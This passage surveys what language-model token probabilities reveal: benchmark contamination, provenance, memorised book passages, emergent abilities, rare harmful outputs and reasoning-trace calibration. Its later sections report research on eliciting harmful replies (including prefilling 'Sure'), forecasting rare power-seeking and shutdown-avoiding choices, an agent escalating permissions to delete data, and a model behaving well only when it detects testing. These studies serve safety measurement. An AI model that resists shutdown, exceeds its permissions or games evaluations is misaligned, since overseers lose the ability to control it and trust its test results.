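If a model hasn't seen the benchmark, some orders will still score higher than others, but the published order is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Its chance of being in the top four is therefore four in a thousand. This holds however the model works and however predictable the questions are, because every shuffle contains the same questions, with the same dates, style and difficulty.

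A single text has no set of alternatives that differ from it only in whether the model has seen them. A paraphrase or a newer article differs in other ways too. Turning a Min-K% score of −4.26 into a p-value, the probability that an unseen text would score at least as high, therefore requires assumptions about what unseen texts look like.

Most benchmarks are too long to score in one piece, so Oren's team split them into blocks, compared the published order with shuffles within each block, and tested whether the average difference was greater than zero. In 1.4-billion-parameter models that they had deliberately contaminated, they could detect test sets of 1,000 examples that appeared only a few times in the training data. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in five public models.

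A high p-value doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark, because the test detects only memory of the order. It will miss questions that appeared one at a time on different web pages, or in a file that the developer shuffled before training. It can also give false positives if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a benchmark runs from easy to hard or groups its questions by topic, even a model that wasn't trained on it may give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

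### Tracing a model by its training order

Developers usually shuffle their training data too, which makes a similar test possible for an entire training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this test to find out whether one model is a copy or a fine-tuned version of another.

Their test relies on the fact that language models remember recent training text slightly better than earlier text. The tester needs a list of training texts $x_i$ and the step $t_i$ at which the original model saw each one. The test statistic is a rank correlation $\rho$, which is positive if later texts tend to have higher probabilities:

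$$\phi = \rho\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Dividing by the probabilities from an unrelated reference model removes much of the difference in how predictable the texts are. If the suspect model has no connection to the training run, its probabilities can't depend on the shuffled order of that run's data, so the p-value is valid whatever the data contains.

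The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected clearly with enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, and got p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six. According to the paper's appendix, they used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for each Pythia model and 1 million or 5 million for each OLMo model, though the main text gives much smaller numbers, in tokens. For unrelated models such as Llama 3 8B, every p-value was above 0.1.

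The test's result depends heavily on the reference model. With 20 million tokens, testing one Pythia model against its own training order gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference, $8 \times 10^{-3}$ with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with a closely related Pythia model.

The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that researchers often use. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities correlated with the order of the original Pile (p = $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$) and not with the order of the version without duplicates (p = 0.91).

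Kuditipudi and colleagues then repeated the test without reading any probabilities from the suspect model. They gave OLMo 7B the first 16 tokens of 3 million training texts, sampled the next token, and counted how often it matched the real one:

| Draws per text | Total draws | Rank correlation with the true log-probabilities | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 0.71 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
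| 4 | 12 million | 0.85 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | 48 million | 0.92 | $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |

With one draw, the estimate for each text is either 0 or 1, which is too coarse to measure that text's probability. One draw is still enough for the test, which needs only a trend across 3 million texts, because the sampling errors largely cancel out. The p-value is slightly higher for 16 draws than for 4, so more than a few draws seem to add little.

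Sampling is affordable but takes many requests. The researchers estimate that sampling 8 million sequences of 8 tokens would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It would take 56 million requests for one token each.

Another version needs only text that the suspect model wrote, not access to the model itself. The tester repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, though it varied widely between trials because only two retrained copies were available.

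All three versions require the training order, which developers of closed models don't publish. They can help a developer catch someone who has copied its model, but not an author who wants to find a book in somebody else's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check their results.

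### Passages that a model can reproduce

If a model has memorised a passage well, its probabilities can be strong evidence that it was trained on the passage, even for a single text. The usual test for memorisation gives the model the start of a passage, often 50 tokens, and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly. Either result, yes or no, can be misleading.

Suppose 49 of the 50 tokens each have probability 0.95 and the other has 0.4, while a different token has 0.6 in that position. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the passage counts as not memorised. But the probability of the whole passage is $0.95^{49} \times 0.4$, or 0.032, so sampling at temperature 1 will produce it about once in 31 attempts. Conversely, if every token is the most probable one but has a probability of only 0.6, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, while sampling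 at temperature 1 would do so about 8 times in a trillion.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, replace the yes or no with the chance of getting the passage at least once in $n$ attempts. If its probability is $q$, that chance is:

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

The passage with a probability of 0.032 has a just over 50 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 22 attempts, and a 96 per cent chance in 100. One prompt-scoring pass gives $q$, the passage's probability in a single attempt, so nobody has to generate samples to calculate these chances. Even low probabilities matter for a service with millions of users, where a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts may appear quite often.

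Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to whole books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They moved through each book in small steps, and at each one calculated the probability that a model would continue 50 tokens of the book with the next 50. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of at least 0.5 to passages that covered about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. A probability of 0.5 over 50 tokens requires a geometric mean of about 0.986 per token, which is very hard to explain for original prose unless the model has trained on it.

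Even then, the probabilities don't identify the source, because a model could have learned a famous passage from quotations, reviews or fan sites as well as from a copy of the book. A low probability also doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data, since models forget or never memorise most of the text they are trained on. Extraction and membership tests may also identify different texts. In their 2025 experiments, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a training text and how well LiRA detected it.

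## Can they reveal answers and behaviours too rare to appear in samples?

A near miss is an answer or behaviour that has real probability but doesn't appear in the samples testers take, such as a memorised passage that a model reproduces once in a thousand attempts. Near misses matter for judging both what a model can do and how it will behave.

A model can narrowly miss the right answer by ranking it second or third. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.40, greedy decoding picks the wrong answer every time. The model then gets the same score as one that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion.

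When an unwanted reply has a small probability, the danger depends on how many people use the model. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The chance that 1,000 tests produce no harmful replies is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent, yet a million uses will produce about 100. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 harmful replies in a million uses.

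### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities look absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method often creates the jump. For example, a model might have the same chance of getting each token right in a ten-token answer to a sum, while the test gives credit only if all ten are right.

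| Probability of each right token | Average log-probability | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 59.9% |

The log-probability improves steadily from the first row to the last, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found this pattern when they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When they switched to a score that gives partial credit, the sudden gains became gradual. They also reported that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

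The smooth score shows progress that exact match misses, but an answer with nine of ten digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct total. The choice of score also doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, even under continuous scores, performance on some tasks stays at chance until the model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold.

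Even when the right answer's probability rises smoothly with model size, it is a poor predictor of when a larger model will start to pass a multiple-choice test, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right letter, B, a probability of 0.20 and the other three letters 0.10 each, with the rest on tokens that aren't letters. It gets the question right. A larger model gives B 0.35 and C 0.45, so it gets the question wrong, although its probability for B is 75% higher.

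*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from the right answer's log-probability to accuracy in five model families on 12 benchmarks. Each step weakened the score's relationship with the amount of computation used in training, and much of the weakening came from the steps that bring in the wrong options. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

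Averaging over a whole benchmark can make forecasts more accurate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a series of small models to predict the average log-probability of right answers in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, then converted it into accuracy. The forecasts were within 2 points on four tasks but missed by an average of about 7 points on four others. So the right answer's probability can reveal that a model is close to gaining an ability, but it predicts less reliably when the model will pass a test.

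### Asking the same question 10,000 times

For behaviours, the most direct evidence comes from sampling many replies to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The researchers took one greedy reply to each request and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and a trained classifier judged which replies were harmful.

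| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One greedy reply per request isn't enough to separate Llama 3.1 8B from Phi-4 with any confidence, but larger samples separate them clearly. Larger samples can also reverse the order of two models. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

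With this many samples, the classifier's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The Olmo result suggests the classifier does better than that. If all of Olmo's flagged replies were mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to explain the Llama results. That argument fails if the classifier makes more mistakes on some models' replies than on others'.

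The rates also depend on how a service samples. If every harmful reply to some request must begin with a token whose probability is 0.0001, top-p sampling will usually remove that token, so no harmful reply can appear. The reported probability would then overstate the danger to ordinary users. But a small change in the request could undo this protection. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten.

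### Forecasting the worst queries

Sampling 10,000 replies shows how a model handles one request, but users will also send requests that no tester thought of. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict how bad the worst of those requests will be.

They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Most queries have a very low one, so much of the risk comes from a few unusual queries. A larger deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test does. The method estimates how extreme they will be:

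1. Draw $m$ test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, one in 100 scores −1.53 and one in two scores 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out $S(\psi)$, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$.
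4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ should reach, which is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line straight. On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor.

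Suppose the top 1 per cent of test queries have a probability of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1 per cent have at least 0.001. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, which is a factor of 0.75. Repeating that factor gives the forecasts in the last three rows:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query should reach |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 |
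| 1,000,000 | 0.054 |

In the test, no query produced the behaviour more than about once in 1,000 replies. The forecast is that one of a million queries will produce it about once in 18 replies.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared them with what happened in much larger sets. The comparison method fits a normal curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that $-\ln p$ is log-normally distributed. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

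| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the tail fit is off by a factor of 6 or 7 and the log-normal fit by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. More test queries improved the tail fit but made the log-normal fit worse. The log-normal curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, and a modest error about the extreme ones leads to a very large error in the estimate of how many exceed a threshold.

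The tail fit's advantage is much smaller for the worst query. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But the tail fit underestimated less often, in 34 per cent of cases compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a safety test.

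The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Deployment queries have to resemble test queries, but people who attack a model adapt their prompts to whatever works. The ten highest scores have to lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and those scores vary from one test set to another. The experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they haven't shown it.

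### Drawing from a worse model and correcting for it

The tail forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query. If only one sentence counts as the behaviour, prompt scoring gives its probability in a single pass. But a harmful reply can take many forms, and estimating their total probability by plain sampling takes thousands of replies per query.

Importance sampling reduces that number. The tester draws replies from a different model, the proposal, that produces the behaviour much more often, and then corrects for the difference. If $p(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the model of interest, $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ replies is:

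$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose only one reply is harmful, and its probability is 0.001 under the model and 0.5 under the proposal. About 50 of 100 draws from the proposal will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated probability of a harmful reply is therefore about 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.001. The standard error is 10 per cent of that value, and plain sampling would need 99,900 draws to match it.

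The method fails when the proposal rarely produces some versions of the behaviour. Suppose two harmful replies each have a true probability of 0.0005, and the proposal produces the first half the time and the second once in a million draws. A hundred draws will almost certainly miss the second, so the estimate will be about 0.0005, half the true total. If the second reply turns up once, it counts as 0.0005/0.000001, or 500, which averaged over the hundred draws raises the estimate to about 5, an impossible probability. The average over endless repetitions would still be correct, but that doesn't help a tester who runs the method once.

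Long replies make this worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the weight $p(y)/q(y)$ is a product of one ratio per token. If the proposal's probability is 10 per cent too low for every token, the weight of a 50-token reply is about 190 times too large.

Angell and colleagues create their proposal model by activation steering. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The researchers average these over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they also blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch to the original after the first few tokens.

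This gave roughly the same estimates as plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that probability, 500 replies from plain sampling would include no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues instead retrain part of the model to make the behaviour more common, with a penalty that limits how far the model's token probabilities move. They object that steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get when it is very rare. They tested their method on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word.

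For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less computing than plain sampling on average, including the computing used to train the proposal. For more common events, it can use more computing than plain sampling. It needed about 59 times as much for one event with a probability of 0.0026, the appearance of "the", "was" and "and" in that order.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of a proposal. The method starts many replies and pauses them at intervals to shift effort towards those that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look likely to do so. Each reply starts with a weight of 0.01, so these two have a total weight of 0.02 and the others have 0.98. The method copies the two at random until there are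 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and thins out the others to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. If three of the 50 copies end in harmful replies, they add 0.0012 to the estimated probability of a harmful reply.

Because the weights always sum to one, the estimate is right on average no matter how poor the method's guesses are about what looks promising, though poor guesses make it less efficient. The tester can also change the definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same replies, which is risky with a proposal built for the old definition. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety tasks.

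*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "still in its infancy". Its method repeatedly makes local changes to complete texts, favouring texts that score highly on the property of interest. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang's team were testing it against their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

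### When the rare thing is the input

In these experiments the prompt is fixed and the reply is random. Wu and Hilton instead draw the input at random and use greedy decoding, so each input has only one possible output. They use the term "low-probability estimation" for the problem of estimating how often the output will have some property that is too rare to show up in samples.

The researchers used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code. The target was a single output token with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, while the methods they were testing could use only 65,536.

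One approach is importance sampling over inputs. The same formula applies, with $p$ and $q$ now giving the probability of the input. Gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the target's logit, guide the search towards inputs that might produce the target. The other approach records a set of the model's activations for each ordinary input instead of searching for such inputs. It splits each set into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial sets. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

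Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still favour more work on activations because a search has to find an example before it can estimate anything. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the outputs as random.

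Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same tiny models again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They confirmed that the input searches often found nothing for the rarest targets and so gave estimates of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

Their alternative breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It samples activations from a fitted model, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If one in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. This method was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. Recombination did better when underestimates were treated as much worse, because it mostly overestimates.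 A developer deciding whether to release a model and a team deciding where to spend its checking time might therefore reasonably choose different methods.

### One word at a time

For the simplest kind of event, whether a particular word appears in the reply, token probabilities make nearly all of this machinery unnecessary. The tester samples ordinary replies and adds up the word's probability at each position until it appears or the reply ends. If $v$ is the word (assumed to be one token), the estimate from one reply of $L$ tokens is:

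$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

Suppose the sums for three replies are 0.00007, 0.00001 and 0.00004. The estimated chance that the word appears is their average, 0.00004, even though none of the three replies contains it. Counting the word's appearances in three replies would give almost no information about an event that happens once in 25,000 replies.

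Yang and colleagues used this calculation to get reference values for testing their own method. The calculation's standard error was 0.74 per cent for the rarest events in 50-token GPT-2 texts. Their trained proposal, with 128 samples per estimate, was typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth in 95 per cent of attempts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reference values took far more computing and the trained proposal is meant for events that no single token can define. But it shows how useful a token's probability is when the event is the appearance of that token.

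A top-20 list isn't enough for this, since a word with a probability of one in a million will almost never be on it. The tester needs the probability of a named token, which open-source software like vLLM can return. The other methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a word's probability | How often the word appears in replies to one prompt | The word's probability at every position |
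| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | The worst queries in a large deployment | Prompt scoring, or many samples per query |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | How often one prompt leads to a behaviour | A way to continue partial replies, and activations in the published version |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | How often one prompt leads to a behaviour | Token probabilities, and activations that the tester can change |
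| Retrained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | How often one prompt leads to a behaviour | Token probabilities and the model's weights |
| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | How often random inputs produce a token | The weights, to calculate gradients |
| Activation methods (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | How often random inputs produce a token | Activations and the final layer's weights |

The importance sampling formula uses only $p(y)$ and $q(y)$. Someone with prompt scoring but no access to the weights could therefore try the same model with a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as the proposal. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as a possible way to build a proposal. A prompt gives less control than steering, so it is probably more likely to miss some versions of the behaviour.

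### From a keyword to a plan

The tail forecasts with errors of 0.76 to 0.84 are for the probability of a single word. Jones and colleagues gave the model the query and the start of a harmful sentence, then read the probability that the next word would be the one that reveals the dangerous information. If a model starts that sentence once in a million replies but then completes it with the keyword 90 per cent of the time, the keyword's probability is 0.9, while the chance of getting the information in this form is 0.0000009. The researchers say the keyword measure requires an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

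Their other measures have different faults. The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every paraphrase. Counting sampled replies that contain the keyword includes paraphrases, but it also counts any refusal or safety warning that mentions the substance, so it only approximates how often the model gives useful instructions. Jones and colleagues tried this third measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, so forecasting can work for sampled replies as well as for reported probabilities.

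A small probability also isn't evidence of a disposition. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so an alarming word always has some chance of appearing. The text that follows it matters more. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, the model may still refuse after saying it. A tester can start the reply with "Sure" and sample continuations. If 2 per cent of them are harmful, replies that start this way add 0.00002 to the total probability of a harmful reply.

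The same caution applies to tests of misaligned actions, in which a model works against what its developers or users want. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine, and gave each assistant two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability of the option that showed the unwanted trait. The tail fit predicted the highest elicitation probabilities well, with an average error of 0.05. But the researchers warn that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it isn't given options.

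The probability of a rare behaviour is harder to estimate for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. No single token's probability gives the probability of this event. The agent must issue a delete command, but it may also issue one in a routine clean-up, or without the permission needed for it to work. The agent could also reach the same result through a great many sequences of actions, each with a tiny probability, so scoring one sequence gives a lower limit that may be too small to be useful. What the agent does next also depends on what its tools return.

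The researchers suggest using the delete command only to guide the search, by making it more common in the proposal, and then checking separately whether the agent actually deleted anything. This is a sensible use of a token's probability, but their main experiments only cover texts of up to 50 tokens. Even requiring three words instead of one made the problem much harder. With training included, the method at best used 35 times less computation than plain sampling when the words had to appear in a fixed order, and 11 times less when they could appear in any order.

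Wu and Hilton consider a model that checks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Ordinary test queries could miss its bad behaviour completely. They propose estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might meet in use. Even a tiny probability could then reveal a behaviour that would be common under the right conditions. Their proposal would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident, and an estimation method that works on large models. The largest model in either study of random inputs had four layers.

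## What do they mean when a model reasons before it answers?

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem, before the answer that the user sees. The answer token's probability is conditional on that particular trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. If the trace ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, and the reported probability mostly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

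Another run could produce another trace and another conclusion. The model's overall probability for an answer $a$ to a question $x$ takes in every trace $z$ that it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

As Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, one completion shows only one of these traces.

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's reasoning traces on a question lead to A and 40 per cent lead to B, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer the trace reached and 0.01 to the other. Someone who sends one request will probably see A with a reported probability of 0.99, but about four times in ten the same request will return B, also at 0.99. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598.

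Turning the reasoning off and reading the letter's probability straight after the question doesn't recover the 0.598. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats that "non-thinking" probability as a separate quantity. It describes how the model answers without reasoning, and those answers may be much worse.

### Averaging over traces

Nobody can list all the traces, but sampling takes care of the weights, because likely traces turn up often. The tester samples $K$ traces, reads the probability of A after each, and averages:

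$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(A \mid x, z_k)$$

If six of ten traces lead to A, the average probability of A is 0.598. Another ten traces might split differently, and reading the probabilities doesn't remove that variation. In this example, the variance per trace is 0.240 for counting final answers and 0.231 for averaging the probabilities. With ten traces, the standard error drops from 0.155 to 0.152, so 96 traces with probabilities give about the same precision as 100 without them. A tester who can only count answers loses very little precision when every conditional probability is close to 0 or 1.

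Using probabilities instead of counted answers greatly reduces the number of traces needed only if the traces leave the model undecided. Suppose the probability of A is 0.70 after 60 per cent of traces and 0.45 after the rest. The overall figure is again 0.60, but the variance per trace is just 0.015, so ten traces with probabilities give as precise an estimate as 160 counted answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the same reduction in variance in training. Its method rewards a trace with the probability the model gives the right answer after it, instead of sampling an answer and marking it, which removes one source of randomness.

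Scoring an answer's probability can lose its advantage over sampling when the answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose five wordings are acceptable and their total probability after some reasoning trace is 0.6, all of it on one wording. A tester who scores one wording at random and multiplies by five gets an estimate of 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The variance is 1.44, six times the variance of sampling an answer and checking it. Zhou's team prove that this is the worst case, and they chose to sample answers in their own experiments.

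Counting answers is also an old way to improve accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples several traces and returns the most common answer. The paper also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its trace and answer together, but this did not help in one test, where accuracy was 74.1 per cent against 74.4 for the plain vote. One reason not to expect much from weighting is that likely traces already get more votes by being sampled more often.

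Newer methods combine reasoning traces while the model writes the answer. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) averages the logits for each answer token over several traces. This suits programs and essays, which are hard to combine by majority vote, but it doesn't estimate an answer's overall probability. In the example with six traces for A and four for B, averaging the logits gives A a probability of 0.71 rather than a value near its 0.6 share of the traces.

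*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses an approximation that takes less compute, reducing the reasoning trace to at most ten important tokens. It changes one of these tokens at a time, considering only alternatives with a probability above 0.01. This seems likely to miss traces that take a different approach from the start.

### Does the answer's probability still track correctness?

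*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, judged before it starts, from the chance that a particular answer is right, judged after seeing the reasoning trace. A sound derivation is evidence for its conclusion, so the second probability can rightly be higher, though it should be lower after a bad derivation. A reported 0.99 therefore isn't necessarily overconfident.

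Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that it often isn't. They tested open-weight models that read images as well as text, and measured how well different scores put right answers ahead of wrong ones. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems:

| | No trace | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
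|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by the answer's probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

The model trained to reason was the most accurate, but its answer probabilities were useless for finding its mistakes. Agreement among ten answers, which can be measured without probabilities, became a much better way to find mistakes.

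To test whether the model was reading its answer off the trace, Welch and her or his colleagues would have needed to remove it.

For 3,900 answers to questions about photographs, they replaced every mention of the final answer in the trace with a mask and scored the same answer again. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had reached without a trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking random tokens did a lot of damage by itself, so the test is harder to interpret there.

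The pattern has exceptions. On expert-level exam questions, the reasoning model's answer probabilities kept much of their value (0.357, down from 0.450), and averaging the log-probabilities of answers over ten completions ranked the answers better than agreement did (0.556 versus 0.455). On pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, agreement became a worse signal too.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found the same saturation in text-only maths. Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 81.0 per cent of one set of problems right, and the calibration error of its answer tokens was 0.190, equal to its error rate. The two figures also matched on the other two sets, as they would if the model gave practically every answer a probability of 1.

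Averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning trace, lowered the error to 0.144, or to 0.128 with a geometric mean. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, the better of these two scores beat the score from the answer tokens alone.

As in the earlier comparison of stated confidence and token probabilities, this may only mean that the score's usual level happens to be close to the model's accuracy on the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 82 per cent on the easier GSM8K problems to 35 per cent on a harder version, while the calibration error of the plain average rose from 0.053 to 0.457. Those figures imply the average was around 0.8 both times.

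Reasoning models may be better at stating their confidence in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.48 for other models. Models can still be overconfident when this correlation is high, and *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found overconfidence in every model it tested. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are less well calibrated where they are less accurate, which is where a reliable warning would help most.

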